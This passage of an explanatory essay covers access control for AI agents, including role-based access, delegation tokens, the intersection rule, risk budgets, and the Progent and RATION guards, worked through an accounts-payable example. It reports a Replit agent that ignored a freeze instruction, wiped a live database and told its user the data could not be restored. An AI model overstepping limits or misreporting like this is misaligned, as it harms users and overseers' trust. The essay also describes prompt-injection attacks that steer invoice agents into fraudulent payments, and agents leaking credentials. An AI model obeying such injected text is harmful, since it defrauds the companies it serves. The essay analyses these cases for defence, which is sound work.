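NIST admits that today's standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. Its project aims to close this gap and will end in a practice guide with example builds. NCCoE is taking comments on a rolling basis in the meantime. The August post describes some of the gaps. Access that exists only when it is needed is still far from universal. Consumer agents are an even harder problem, because a shop has little control over a customer's agent and may be unable to distinguish it from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login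 standards, has only begun work on agent credentials tied to a user's identity. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains another widely used login standard, similarly reports that people and agents expect fine-grained access decisions from infrastructure that is still maturing.

### The accounts-payable agent as a user

The company now gives the matching half of Ruth's job to an agent. It registers the agent as AP-1, names Ruth as its owner, and creates a role for it called Agent matching. The 1996 formulas need no change, because AP-1 simply becomes a fourth member of U:

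UA′ = UA ∪ { (AP-1, Agent matching) }

PA′ = PA ∪ { (read purchase order, Agent matching), (mark invoice as matched, Agent matching) }

Giving AP-1 a separate role is safer than reusing the existing Match invoice role, even though both have the same two permissions. If somebody later lets the human matchers reopen closed invoices, AP-1 won't gain that permission too.

| | Agent uses Ruth's login | Agent has its own identity and role |
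|---|---|---|
| Permissions within reach | 4 | 2 |
| Can change bank details | Yes | No |
| Name in the log | Ruth | AP-1 |
| How to stop the agent | Disable Ruth's login, which locks her out too | Disable AP-1 |

Suppose in June an auditor finds an $8,400 invoice from March that somebody wrongly marked as matched. If Ruth and the agent share a login, Ruth can blame the agent and nobody can disprove it, or she may be blamed for a mistake that wasn't hers. NIST points out that this matters most in areas such as finance and health, which need *non-repudiation*, meaning that whoever carried out a transaction can't plausibly deny it later. Separate identities let the auditor tell which of them did it, but don't by themselves make anyone accountable, because AP-1 can't answer for anything. The company relies on the registry entry that names Ruth for accountability, and that entry is useful only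 while somebody keeps it up to date.

The second gain is that an administrator can work out what AP-1 can do without predicting what it will try. UA′ and PA′ alone determine whether it can change a supplier's bank details. In the Coalition's first failure scenario, an invoice agent with broad write access runs under a shared account, and an attacker uses prompt injection to make it alter supplier records and start fraudulent payments. AP-1 could do neither, even if it read the same malicious text. It could still mark a false invoice as matched, because its role includes that.

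This analysis covers only what is in the tables. Microsoft warns that an agent with access to email, files and a ticketing system may look low-risk in each system, while the combination lets it do things that nobody approved as a whole. If AP-1 can also send email, the payment system's tables won't show that it can email the company's purchase orders to a stranger.

The analysis also covers only the credentials that the company meant AP-1 to have. NIST warns that even an agent with strict limits may exploit a vulnerability or find credentials left behind. If AP-1 can read a file containing Ruth's password, it can again obtain four permissions, whatever PA′ contains.

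Agents can also give credentials away. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* reports tests by Okta, an identity company, on agents built with the open-source platform OpenClaw. Researchers asked one agent to complete a form for a fictitious business, and it entered all its stored passwords, keys and tokens into a visible field, though no attacker had asked for them. Another agent handed over a refresh token and then warned the researchers that somebody should revoke it. A refresh token lets a program obtain new short-lived tokens, so giving one away can undo most of the benefit of short lifetimes. SC Media recommends that agents not hold the credentials themselves. In the office, a separate program could hold AP-1's key and attach it to approved requests, so that AP-1 could not disclose it.

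### A deleted database

Agents with valid access have also done real damage outside tests like Okta's. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the live database. He wrote on X that the database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to recover it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable, and announced an automatic separation between development and live databases.

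Most of the seven steps would not have helped. Lemkin was at the keyboard, so the agent already had a person watching it. A unique credential would have improved the log, but nobody doubted which agent had acted. Short-lived tokens would have made no difference during a working session, and revocation would have come too late to stop a single command. A review beforehand might have caught the excessive access.

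A role without permission to change the live database would have stopped the deletion, and Masad's fix has much the same effect. Lemkin had told the model to observe a freeze, but the agent could ignore that instruction. He was relying on a story that "the agent will only do X" instead of a hard boundary, which Microsoft lists as a common pitfall.

The incident fits the view that old bad practice is to blame, since Saltzer and Schroeder were already recommending least privilege in 1975. It gives less support to the emphasis on identity, because a separate identity would have been useful mainly as something to attach the narrow role to. If an agent shares a developer's login, an administrator can't remove the agent's access to the live database without also removing the developer's. A single case can't show how many agent failures come from old mistakes, and NIST's August post gives no count.

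### Agents without a stable job

A role suits Ruth because her job will be much the same next month, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Booth and colleagues asked in the concept paper how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", but they left the question open.

Microsoft describes how an agent can end up with too much access. A team gives the agent a broad Reader role because the work seems to involve only reading. Then the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. Nobody wants to redesign the role, so the team grants broader access than it intended.

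Microsoft's answer is to build roles around small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than departments. The agent keeps a minimal role most of the time and gets a further one only while a task requires it. AP-1 would normally have only the Agent matching role active. If an invoice didn't match, AP-1 could activate a second role for ten minutes to draft a query to the supplier. The 1996 model already lets users switch roles on and off within a session, so the time limit is the main addition.

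Someone or something still has to decide when AP-1 may activate the second role. If AP-1 decides for itself, it can in effect use every permission in both roles. If Ruth has to approve each activation, she may start approving them without checking. Another program could make the decision if it had reliable data about the task, such as whether the invoice failed to match.

This works fairly well for accounts payable, where Ruth could list most of the tasks on one sheet of paper. It would be much harder to do for an agent told to help the finance team with whatever comes up.

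### One role per agent

Giving every agent its own narrow role could also leave administrators with far too many roles. Ten clerks who needed the same twelve permissions took 120 entries without roles and 22 with one shared role. If the company instead gives ten agents a role each, every role needs twelve entries for permissions and one for its member. The total is 130 entries, ten more than without roles.

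It is better to give each agent its own identity and each task a single role. The reasons for separate identities don't require separate roles for agents that do the same work. Twenty copies of AP-1 could all hold the Agent matching role, which would take twenty entries for the members and two for the permissions. Giving each copy its own role would take sixty entries.

Sharing roles doesn't help if the company wants to limit who gets paid and how much. The permission "release payment" specifies neither a payee nor an amount. An administrator could try to build these into the roles, with one role for "release payments under $5,000 to supplier 214" and another for each other combination. With 600 suppliers and three payment-size bands, for example, a single operation would need 1,800 roles.

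### The role as a ceiling

Defenders of roles reply that a role only has to set the outer limit on what an agent may do, and other rules can restrict it further. In the Coalition's example, an agent may make a payment only if it holds the invoice-agent role, the person it acts for is an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is no more than 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list, and a risk score is below 70.

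Let M again be the set of requests that the role permits, and let C be the set that meets the further conditions. The guard allows a request only if it belongs to both:

allowed = M ∩ C ⊆ M

Adding a condition can only reduce what the agent may do. If an administrator makes a mistake in the conditions, the role still applies. The 1992 rules allowed for such conditions.

This is also why supporters of the view can criticize roles and still keep them. The concept paper's list of candidate standards has no separate entry for RBAC, but it includes Next Generation Access Control, which bases decisions on attributes, and a role can be one of those. NIST's August post mentions Rich Authorization Requests, a standard that lets a token carry the details of a transaction. A token could then permit one payment of a stated amount to a stated supplier, without anyone creating a role for it.

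Suppose the company lets a second agent, AP-2, release small payments under the Coalition's rule, with the limit in dollars. Assume that the analyst and risk-score conditions hold in every case (all figures are illustrative):

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| $8,400 to the paper merchant | Refused, because the amount is too large |
| $4,900 to a cleaning company that isn't on the list | Refused, because nobody has approved the supplier |
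| $4,900 to the paper merchant | Allowed |
| $4,900 to the paper merchant, twice in one minute | Both allowed |
| $4,900 to the paper merchant, a day after a fraudster changed its bank details | Allowed |

The rule handles the first three requests well. It allows the double payment because it checks each payment separately. Catching the double payment would require a limit on the running total.

The last payment goes through because the rule checks the supplier but not the receiving account. The company could add a condition that holds any payment to a supplier whose account changed in the past thirty days. That would catch this fraud, but it would also delay payment to every honest supplier that had just changed banks.

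## The case for binding every agent to a person's authority

The Coalition's payment rule required, among other things, that the person behind the agent be an accounts-payable analyst. Some designers would base the whole scheme on the person behind the agent. They argue that an agent can't be held accountable for what it does, so it should never hold authority of its own and should always act under the authority of an identified person.

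In the design so far, AP-1 can match invoices at three in the morning because a table gives it the Agent matching role. The registry lists Ruth as AP-1's owner, but the guard never checks that entry. Under the stricter view, AP-1 must, as well as holding the role, show with each request that a particular person has authorized it to act. If Ruth leaves the company, AP-1 can no longer act for her.

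Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, engineers at Microsoft who run agents on a cloud network, argue that every agent should be bound to a person's authority. They conclude in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that agents should never have "independent authority", a position whose logic is more than thirty years old.

### "Speaks for"

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) starts with a user who logs in to a workstation and runs a program that asks a server on another machine for a file. The server receives only a message protected by some encryption key and must determine who is behind the message.

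They treated users, machines, operating systems, programs and keys all as principals. Their logic needs two pieces of notation:

- *A says s* means that principal A makes the statement s, such as "read this file".
- *A ⇒ B*, or "A speaks for B", means that when A says something, the server can believe that B says it too.

If A speaks for B (written A ⇒ B) and A says s, then B says s. Only a channel, such as a wire or a key, can make a statement to a computer directly. Even when Ruth works at her own desk, her keystrokes reach the payment system through a workstation and a key, and the system treats the request as hers because each link speaks for the next. Every computer user therefore depends on software that acts for them.

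"Speaks for" is a strong relation, however. If AP-1 ⇒ Ruth, everything AP-1 says counts as Ruth's word, including an instruction to change a supplier's bank details. Lampson and colleagues therefore added a separate principal, "B for A", which represents B acting on A's behalf. A states that B may act as "B for A" when it quotes A, and B then accepts. A system's access rules can list "AP-1 for Ruth" as a principal with fewer permissions than Ruth has. Lampson and colleagues suggested that each delegation last about 30 minutes, after which B has to ask A for a new one.

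Abadi, Burrows and colleagues studied the same logic further in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (1993). Howell and Kotz later extended it to restricted delegations in *An Access-Control Calculus for Spanning Administrative Domains*. They wanted users to be able to share access with others, who could then share it again, optionally with a tighter limit each time.

### The intersection rule

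Malik and colleagues calculate what an agent may do from three sets. Let A be the permissions in the agent's role, H the permissions of the person who delegates to it, and T the task grant, which covers what the person has handed over for this piece of work. Then:

allowed = A ∩ H ∩ T

In their system the third set comes from the circumstances of the work, such as an open incident and a limit of ten devices.

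Suppose the paper merchant complains to Helen, the company's finance manager, about an unpaid invoice. Helen can read purchase orders and supplier records, email suppliers and release payments. She asks AP-3, an assistant that serves the whole office, to resolve the complaint. AP-3's role includes changing bank details because it also works for Ruth. The merchant mentioned a new bank account, so Helen includes broad permissions in the task grant.

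| Permission | AP-3's role (A) | Helen (H) | Task grant (T) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read purchase order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Email supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read supplier record | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Change bank details | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Release payment | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

The refused bank change is the most important row. The company doesn't let anyone who releases payments change bank details, and Helen releases payments. If the guard checked only AP-3's role, she could get around that rule by asking AP-3 to make the change.

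AP-3 now passes part of the job to a sub-agent, AP-4, which searches old purchase orders. AP-4's role lets it read purchase orders and mark invoices as matched, but AP-3 gives it only the task of reading the merchant's orders. Let E₀ be Helen's own permissions and Eₖ those of the k-th agent in the chain, with role Aₖ and task grant Tₖ:

Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ ∩ Aₖ ∩ Tₖ ⊆ Eₖ₋₁

Helen has four permissions, AP-3 has two of them for this job, and AP-4 has one. AP-4 can't mark an invoice as matched here because AP-3 had no such permission to pass on. A further delegation can shrink the set of permissions or leave it unchanged, but can't enlarge it. This property is called *attenuation*. No agent in the chain can do anything that Helen couldn't do herself, however long the chain grows.

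Attenuation limits which actions delegated agents may take, but not how many they take in total. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two others with the same limit. Each can buy one item without exceeding its own limit, but together they buy two, which is more than the first agent was allowed.

The rule also assumes that the agent works for one person at a time. The OpenID Foundation asks whose permissions apply when an agent serves a chat channel with twelve members, and notes that current frameworks can't represent this situation. If AP-3 answers Ruth, Imran and Marta in one channel and may use only the permissions all three share, it has none, because Marta's only permission is to release payments and Ruth doesn't have it. If AP-3 may instead use any permission that at least one of them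 holds, it has all five permissions in the office, which are enough to register a fake supplier and pay it.

### How tokens carry a delegation

The purchasing system can't ask Helen about every request, so proof of the delegation has to travel with the request. One common method uses OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe how it works:

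1. AP-3 sends an authorization server two tokens, one that represents Helen and one that represents AP-3.
2. The server checks both. Helen's token can include a "may_act" entry, which names AP-3 as a party that may act for her.
3. The server issues a new token for the purchasing system. Its subject is Helen, and its "act" entry names AP-3 as the actor.

AP-3 could also send Helen's token alone and receive a token that names only her. AP-3 would then act *as* Helen instead of on her behalf, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. This is safer than borrowing her password, since the token can be narrow and short-lived, but the purchasing system can't distinguish AP-3 from Helen.

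| | Acting as Helen | Acting on Helen's behalf |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the token | Helen | Helen |
| Actor in the token | None | AP-3 |
| Entry in the log | Helen read order 432 | AP-3, for Helen, read order 432 |

Members of the OpenID Foundation's working group report that firms already let agents act under people's identities in sensitive work. At private equity firms, AI assistants use partners' credentials to read files and email about planned acquisitions. At insurers, agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. This makes the log unreliable and weakens fraud monitoring, which relies on each credential showing one person's habits.

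Chains of agents are harder to handle. When AP-4 takes over from AP-3, its token lists AP-4 as the current actor and AP-3 as an earlier one. The standard requires the receiving system to ignore earlier actors when it decides on access. If the company learns that somebody has tampered with AP-3, the purchasing system can't refuse AP-4 because of AP-3's entry in the token. The authorization server would have to stop issuing tokens to the chain.

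The standard doesn't enforce attenuation either. It suggests narrow scopes and leaves the rest to each company. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft proposal from April, adds that existing standards give no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types.

Signed delegation records build attenuation into the token. Helen signs a record that lets AP-3 read the merchant's purchase orders and email the merchant until three o'clock. AP-3 adds and signs a line that lets AP-4 read the orders until ten past two. The purchasing system checks both signatures and applies both sets of limits. AP-4 can add further limits but can't remove Helen's without invalidating the signatures.

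*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) surveys several such designs. One of these, by Prakash, took 0.049 milliseconds to check a token and rejected all 600 attacks in tests. Checking tokens is therefore unlikely to be too slow, but rejecting the attacks doesn't show that the tokens granted the right permissions.

A valid token can also omit limits that the person set. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to one recipient, and a system that turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail server then checks the credential correctly and lets the agent write to anyone. In Helen's case, a token that contained only "email supplier" would let the agent email any of the 600 suppliers.

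### Eight months on a cloud network

Malik and colleagues report the most detailed field test of this approach among the works discussed here. Their system had governed access for more than 20 agents and 123 human users for eight months, on a network spanning hundreds of data centres.

Each request carries a token from the person who started or delegated the work, the agent's identity, and details of the task. The guard then checks five layers: membership of a permitted group, the tool, the function within the tool, the values in the request, and the circumstances. It refuses the request if any check fails. For example, a rule might let an agent query devices but reject any request that names a production environment.

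The system reportedly allowed no unauthorized changes to systems or data. It blocked all 47 attempts it detected to gain extra privileges, and wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. The agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope because they had hallucinated abilities, so the guard was refusing requests that agents actually made.

The absence of unauthorized writes is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the rules bar agents from changing the core platform or network devices at all. When an agent decides that something there needs fixing, it passes the job to a *playbook*, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have written, tested and approved. An agent without write access would be unlikely to make an unauthorized write whether or not its requests carried a person's token.

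The playbooks that can make these changes run under a system identity and are trusted because people review their code. The study therefore tests the person's authority mainly on reading and lower-stakes changes, and offers little evidence on whether that authority would be enough to control an agent that released payments.

Malik and colleagues evaluated their own deployment and had no comparison group. To show what the person's token adds, they would have needed to run the same agents under the same narrow rules without it. Most refusals came from the layer that checks the values in a request, and a company could use such checks without binding agents to anyone. A harmful action also wouldn't count as unauthorized if the rules allowed it.

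It's also hard to tell how busy the system was. The abstract refers to agents and playbooks that process thousands of operations daily, but the results give 450 agent operations a day and 1,474 playbook runs over the whole measurement period. If the 450 operations were spread evenly among the 123 users, each would answer for fewer than four a day. A person could check that many, but nobody could check the 1,800 actions an hour used in the earlier illustration.

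The results show that a large company can run such a scheme without slowing its agents much, since the average check took 3.2 milliseconds. They also support denying access by default. How much binding agents to a person's authority contributes on its own remains untested.

### The confused deputy

Binding agents to people is most useful against the confused deputy problem that NIST's tenets address. Suppose Imran, who isn't allowed to change bank details, receives a forged letter from the paper merchant and innocently asks AP-3 to update the account. A guard that checks only AP-3's role would allow the change, but the intersection rule blocks it because it also checks Imran's permissions. Giving AP-3 its own identity wouldn't have helped, since its role allows the change.

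The rule offers less protection when the person is entitled to take the action. If Ruth asks AP-3 to process the morning's letters from suppliers, A, H and T all include bank changes, so the rule allows the change the forger requested.

A more privileged agent can also act for a less privileged one. AP-1 matches invoices for Ruth, and AP-2 releases small payments. A fraudulent invoice contains hidden text that leads AP-1 to mark it as matched and tell AP-2 to pay it. If AP-2 uses Ruth's authority, passed on by AP-1, the guard blocks the payment because Ruth can't release payments. But it would also block payment of every legitimate invoice that arrived the same way, so the company would have to let AP-2 act for Marta instead, with a grant to pay matched invoices.

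AP-2 now has all the authority it needs, so AP-1's message doesn't have to grant any. AP-2 pays the fraudulent invoice, and every token involved is valid.

Attenuation restricts permissions, but the problem here came through the data. Zhou and Zhang argue that systems should record which decisions each source may influence, so that a document could supply an amount but not approve a payment. The intersection rule doesn't account for that information. Malik and colleagues also say their design doesn't fully address the problem of agents that feed their output to other agents.

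The OpenID Foundation says that current systems often protect only the connection between two agents and don't pass on the identities behind a request. The last service in a chain may see only the last agent, not the person who started the chain.

### Authority that goes stale

Helen might delegate a job at nine o'clock and move to another department at half past, and AP-3 and AP-4 may still be working on it at ten. In the 1992 logic, a credential lasts only as long as the shortest-lived statement it depends on. OAuth token exchange doesn't link the old token and the new one this tightly, and cancelling the first doesn't generally cancel the second. A company has to build that link itself.

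Tallam sets out three times at which a system could check authority:

- A check at the start is simple, but it misses any later change.
- A check at each access catches the change, but it can leave a job half finished.
- A check before delivery keeps the result from someone who has lost the right to see it, after the agents have done all the work.

Checking authority at each access seems the obvious choice for payments, because a half-finished payment run is easier to deal with than one that nobody was authorized to make.

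Limiting the number of times a token can be used can help where checks are slow. The 15-minute token in the earlier example left room for 450 actions, but a limit of 20 would hold however fast the agent worked. These measures can't recall a payment that the bank has already received. As Zhou and Zhang point out, if a request times out, cancelling the agent's grant prevents another attempt but doesn't reveal whether the first one succeeded.

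Authority can also widen by accident, without an attacker. Tallam, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, describes a fault in a business AI platform that was supposed to confine each user session to one workspace. When the software failed to attach a session to its workspace, it silently continued with general access. In terms of the intersection rule, the system treated the missing T as a set that contained everything. It should have treated T as empty and refused the request, and engineers later changed it to do so.

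The opposite difficulty arises when an agent needs authority and nobody is there to give it. Malik and colleagues require the person to have an active session, which they admit makes it harder for agents to handle incidents after hours. AP-1 couldn't match invoices overnight unless Ruth stayed logged in. Lampson and colleagues had the same problem with jobs that kept running after a user logged out. They considered a permanently available program that would renew the user's credentials, but hadn't worked out the details. Such a program would bring back the standing authority that this view is meant to abolish.

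### A name without knowledge

Suppose AP-3 emails the paper merchant and, trying to be helpful, admits that the company paid late and offers a 10% surcharge. Helen and AP-3 both have permission to email suppliers, and the task grant covers it. The log records that AP-3 sent the email for Helen.

Helen asked AP-3 to sort out a complaint and did not know it would offer money. Zhou and Zhang point out more generally that users state a goal while the agent selects the operations. A signed delegation shows that Helen appointed AP-3, but not that she chose, expected or understood what it did next.

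Lampson and colleagues acknowledge that, in their logic, a system can conclude that "A says s" even though A "may not be present and may never have seen *s*". The conclusion means only that the system may proceed as though A had said it. That is enough for a guard controlling access to a file, but it is a poor basis for disciplining Helen. Whether the law would hold her or the company to the offer is a separate question.

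Refusals can also mislead the person relying on an agent. In one of Tallam's examples, an analyst asks for a summary of a company's liabilities, but the agent collecting the documents is not authorized to read a restricted memo about one of them, and the guard correctly refuses access. If the summary still looks complete, the analyst may sign an incorrect valuation, and the access log would show no violation.

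Better records would make the name in the log more useful. The OpenID Foundation wants each entry to include the grant that permitted the action and the action's context. If the company also kept Helen's original instruction, an investigator could see that she had asked AP-3 to resolve a complaint and had not asked for the surcharge. Helen could then answer for how she used the agent, which she had some control over.

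## The case for task limits and risk budgets

Helen can answer for the surcharge only after the merchant has read AP-3's email. Supporters of task limits want to act before that point. They argue that if fear of punishment can't restrain an agent, the rules have to cap the harm it can do, whatever it is trying to achieve.

Deterrence changes what people choose to do. A prison sentence can also incapacitate, because a burglar in a cell can't break into houses even if he wants to. Ruth's employer uses both. Deterrence is part of the reason she doesn't send the merchant's money to her cousin, since Marta reads the log. The guard incapacitates her by blocking her from releasing payments.

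Deterrence works only when g < p · s, so the company needs a reasonable chance of catching the offender and a sanction severe enough to deter. A limit works without either, because if the system stops AP-2 from paying out more than $20,000 a day (an illustrative figure), nobody can steal more than that through AP-2 in a day, even if p is zero. The limit also caps losses from honest mistakes, and the company can set one without deciding whether a threat can deter an agent.

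The drawback of a limit is that it blocks useful actions along with harmful ones. Roles already incapacitate agents, but rather crudely. They rule out some actions completely and place no limit on how often the holder performs the rest. A risk budget lets the holder take risky actions until their combined risk exceeds a set amount.

### From secret documents to agents

The idea grew out of a complaint that access rules were too strict. In 2004 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, published *Horizontal Integration*, a report on how agencies share intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists (2004) quoted its conclusion that the system of "classification, clearances, and access protection is broken."

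According to The Washington Times (2004), the system of labelling each document by the damage its disclosure could do dated from the 1940s and had barely changed since. JASON wanted agencies to assess how likely each transaction was to lead to a leak instead. Showing a cleared person a document once on a secure screen ("soft access") is less risky than giving them a paper copy ("hard access"), although the document has the same label in both cases.

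JASON proposed raising this risk to its "tolerable maximum (but no higher)" instead of minimizing it, in a passage that Reason's *Open-Source National Security* reproduces. Police, firefighters and medical crews had begun to need intelligence that they had almost never been allowed to see, and an agency that minimized risk by sharing nothing would fail them. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that JASON's report didn't analyse the obstacles to such a change, or the political and bureaucratic interests that the old system served.

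Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, supplied a method. They worked at IBM and the US Department of Defense, and they started from the view that every access decision is a guess about the future. Most leaks of classified information, they noted, come from people with high clearances. They defined risk as expected damage:

risk = (probability of damage) × (value of damage)

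One system places each request on a risk scale with two boundaries. It allows requests below the soft boundary and refuses those above the hard boundary. It also allows requests between the two, but takes precautions, such as extra auditing, and charges the excess risk to the user's line of credit.

In an illustrative case, the soft boundary is at 10 units of risk, the hard boundary is at 100, and an analyst has 100 units of credit. Opening a file with a risk of 35 uses 25 units of credit, the amount above the soft boundary. She can do this four times before her credit runs out. She cannot open a file with a risk of 120, however much credit she has.

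JASON had suggested a similar scheme using tradable tokens. According to Cheng and colleagues, one token would represent the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document on screen for one day. But JASON gave no mathematical model for calculating a token's value.

An organization's credit lines limit only the risk the system charges for, although Cheng and colleagues state that total risk always stays below the sum of those lines. The analyst could open 1,000 files with a risk of 9 each, adding up to 9,000 units of expected damage, and still have all her credit. A person would need weeks to open that many files, but an agent working at the earlier rate of 1,800 actions an hour would need 33 minutes.

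Cheng and colleagues' design also relied on incentives. Managers would periodically compare what each user had achieved with the risk credit they had used, reward those with the best return and adjust their credit. A program can easily enforce the credit limit on AP-2, but the rewards don't carry over because AP-2 has no salary or career. Without them, AP-2 has no motive to use its credit carefully, so whoever sets an agent's limit has to choose it more carefully than Cheng and colleagues needed to for an analyst.

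Few organizations adopted any of this. Du and colleagues suggest that older methods such as RBAC may have balanced security and usefulness well enough while users were people. In March 2026 Li and colleagues proposed keeping roles for agents and adding limits on "aggregated risks". They warned that one alternative, writing ever finer permissions, produces policies that are hard to specify, verify and maintain at scale. They offered their proposal as a research direction and gave no formula or budget.

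### A running total for payments

The general rule needs only addition. Let r be the estimated risk of the action that an agent proposes, R the total risk of the actions it has already carried out in this task or period, and B the budget. The guard allows an action that the role permits if

R + r ≤ B

and then adds r to R. A refused action adds nothing.

Suppose the company gives AP-2 a daily budget of $600 in expected losses. The company estimates a 0.1% chance that an ordinary payment is wrong, 10% if the supplier changed banks in the past month, and 40% if the payment repeats one made the same day. These figures are illustrative, and the company assumes that it loses the whole amount of a wrong payment.

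| Proposed payment | Risk (r) | Total if allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,900 to the paper merchant | $4.90 | $4.90 | Allowed |
| The same $4,900 a minute later | $1,960 | $1,964.90 | Refused |
| $3,000 to a printer that changed banks last week | $300 | $304.90 | Allowed |
| $4,000 to a caterer that changed banks yesterday | $400 | $704.90 | Refused |
| $2,000 to a courier | $2 | $306.90 | Allowed |

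This improves on the Coalition's rule, which allowed the double payment. It is also less strict than a thirty-day hold on every supplier that changes banks, because the printer gets paid. The printer might still be the supplier with the fraudster's account. The company has accepted that 10% risk once, and the budget stops it from doing so repeatedly.

The weak point is the assumption that 0.1% of payments are wrong. If an injected instruction has taken over AP-2, the error rate will be far higher, but the program that adds up the risk will still use 0.1%. At $4.90 of estimated risk each, AP-2 could make 122 payments of $4,900 before the budget ran out. Those payments would total $597,800, almost a thousand times the loss that the company thought it had capped.

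Measuring risk by the payment amount is cruder but avoids this. If r is the amount and B is $20,000, AP-2 can make four payments of $4,900 and the guard blocks the fifth. The limit doesn't use probability estimates, so it holds even if they are all wrong. But it treats the courier and the suspicious caterer alike, and on a busy day some legitimate invoices will have to wait. For payments, a firm could reasonably use both, with the amount as the outer limit and the estimate as a tighter one inside it.

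All agents that spend from the same budget also have to share one running total. Twenty copies of AP-2 with separate $20,000 limits could pay out $400,000. Even a shared limit can be exceeded if the guard checks two requests at the same time. Suppose the total is $15,000 and two copies each request $4,900. If the guard checks both requests against $15,000, it approves both, because either one alone would bring the total to $19,900. Together they bring it to $24,800, which is $4,800 over the limit.

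Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a budget and a history for each session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the system admits actions one at a time, which would prevent the double check. They also describe ToolFence, which combines budgets with checks on where sensitive values came from. Such a check could block a payment well within budget if AP-2 had found the account number in an incoming invoice.

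### Rules for each tool call

A company can also limit an agent without estimating risk, by writing rules for one task. Tianneng Shi and colleagues proposed such a system, Progent, in 2025. An agent acts by calling tools, which are functions such as "release payment", and filling in their arguments, such as the supplier and the amount. Progent's rules refer to the tools and their arguments, and ordinary code checks every call against the rules before the call runs.

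If Marta asks AP-2 to pay the paper merchant's March invoices, the rules might be:

- Allow "read invoice" for invoices from the paper merchant.
- Allow "release payment" if the supplier is the paper merchant and the amount is no more than $5,000.
- Refuse everything else.

This is a practical way to write the task grant T from the intersection rule. Each task needs its own rules, however, and people won't write them for every request. In the version that Du and colleagues tested, a language model writes the rules from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside, so hidden text in an invoice can't influence them. According to Zhou and Zhang, Progent requires approval before anyone expands the policy.

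Rules like these apply to one call at a time, as the Coalition's payment rule did. Du and colleagues give the example of a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Every call passes because the agent has permission to restart the service, but the restarts keep it down.

The other weakness is that the rules are written before the agent discovers what the task requires. If one of the March invoices refers to a credit note, AP-2 needs to look it up to work out what to pay, but the rules above would refuse the lookup. Du and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which agents have to plan as they go. With no attack under way, the agent completed 68.3% of tasks without any defence and 6.7% with Progent. On AgentDojo, an older benchmark, the drop was only from 86.0% to 80.9%. These figures come from the designers of a competing system,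 but it is plausible that a fixed policy is better suited to tasks that somebody can describe in advance.

### How RATION sets its limits

That competing system is RATION, which Du and colleagues published in October 2026 and call the first to apply quantitative risk-based access control to agents. All eleven authors have ties to Perplexity, and they include all four authors of the March proposal. RATION works in four steps:

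1. *Sort past work.* A language model groups earlier requests into categories, such as paying invoices or answering customers. A fallback category covers requests that fit nowhere else.
2. *Learn what is normal.* For each category, the system lists the tools that agents used in past runs without attacks. It also sets thresholds for three quantities: tool calls, "write/execute" calls that change data or contact an outside party, and tokens, the units of text that the model processes. Each threshold is the 95th percentile of the past runs.
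3. *Write the policy.* When a new request arrives, a language model called the Provisioner picks its category and extracts any explicit limits from the wording. These can fix a value ("send to Alice"), cap a single action ("at most $200 per transfer") or cap a total ("at most three emails").
4. *Check each call.* Ordinary code, the Risk Monitor, compares every proposed call with the policy and keeps the running totals.

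If a call would break an explicit limit or use a tool that isn't on the list, the monitor blocks it and reports the broken rule to the agent. If a call would exceed one of the three thresholds, the monitor holds it and prompts the agent to reread the request and reconsider. The agent can then drop the action or propose it again.

As an illustration, suppose Marta tells AP-2 to pay the paper merchant's March invoices, at most $5,000 each and $12,000 in total. The company has records of 40 similar runs. Sorted from fewest to most write/execute calls, the 38th run gives the 95th percentile, say 8 calls. AP-2 has already paid the merchant $4,900 twice, so the running total is $9,800.

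| AP-2 proposes to | Result |
|---|---|
| Pay $1,500 to a cleaning company named in hidden text | Blocked, because the payee is wrong |
| Change the merchant's bank details | Blocked, because past runs never used that tool |
| Pay the merchant another $4,900 | Blocked, because the total would be $14,700 |
| Send an email that would be its ninth write/execute call | Held, and AP-2 has to reconsider |

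The first three are hard limits in the sense that the argument for incapacitation requires, but the fourth is not. After each pause, the monitor raises the threshold by half so that it doesn't interrupt the agent repeatedly at the same level. A limit of 8 becomes 12, then 18, then 27. The threshold rises even if the agent drops the action.

Du and colleagues state no ceiling for these increases. If an agent keeps deciding that its actions are necessary, eleven pauses raise the threshold from 8 to 692. AP-2 could then make a write call for each of the company's 600 suppliers, if no hard limit applied. At each pause, the decision also falls to the same model that may have been fooled. The pauses help if the agent has drifted and a reminder brings it back, but they don't remove any of its options, so it is misleading to think of the threshold as a budget.

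Hard stops at the thresholds would regularly interrupt legitimate work. By construction, about one ordinary run in twenty exceeds the 95th percentile of a quantity, so hard stops on three quantities could affect up to 15% of runs. The company could instead set a hard ceiling far above the threshold, for example at 30 calls, and keep the pauses below it.

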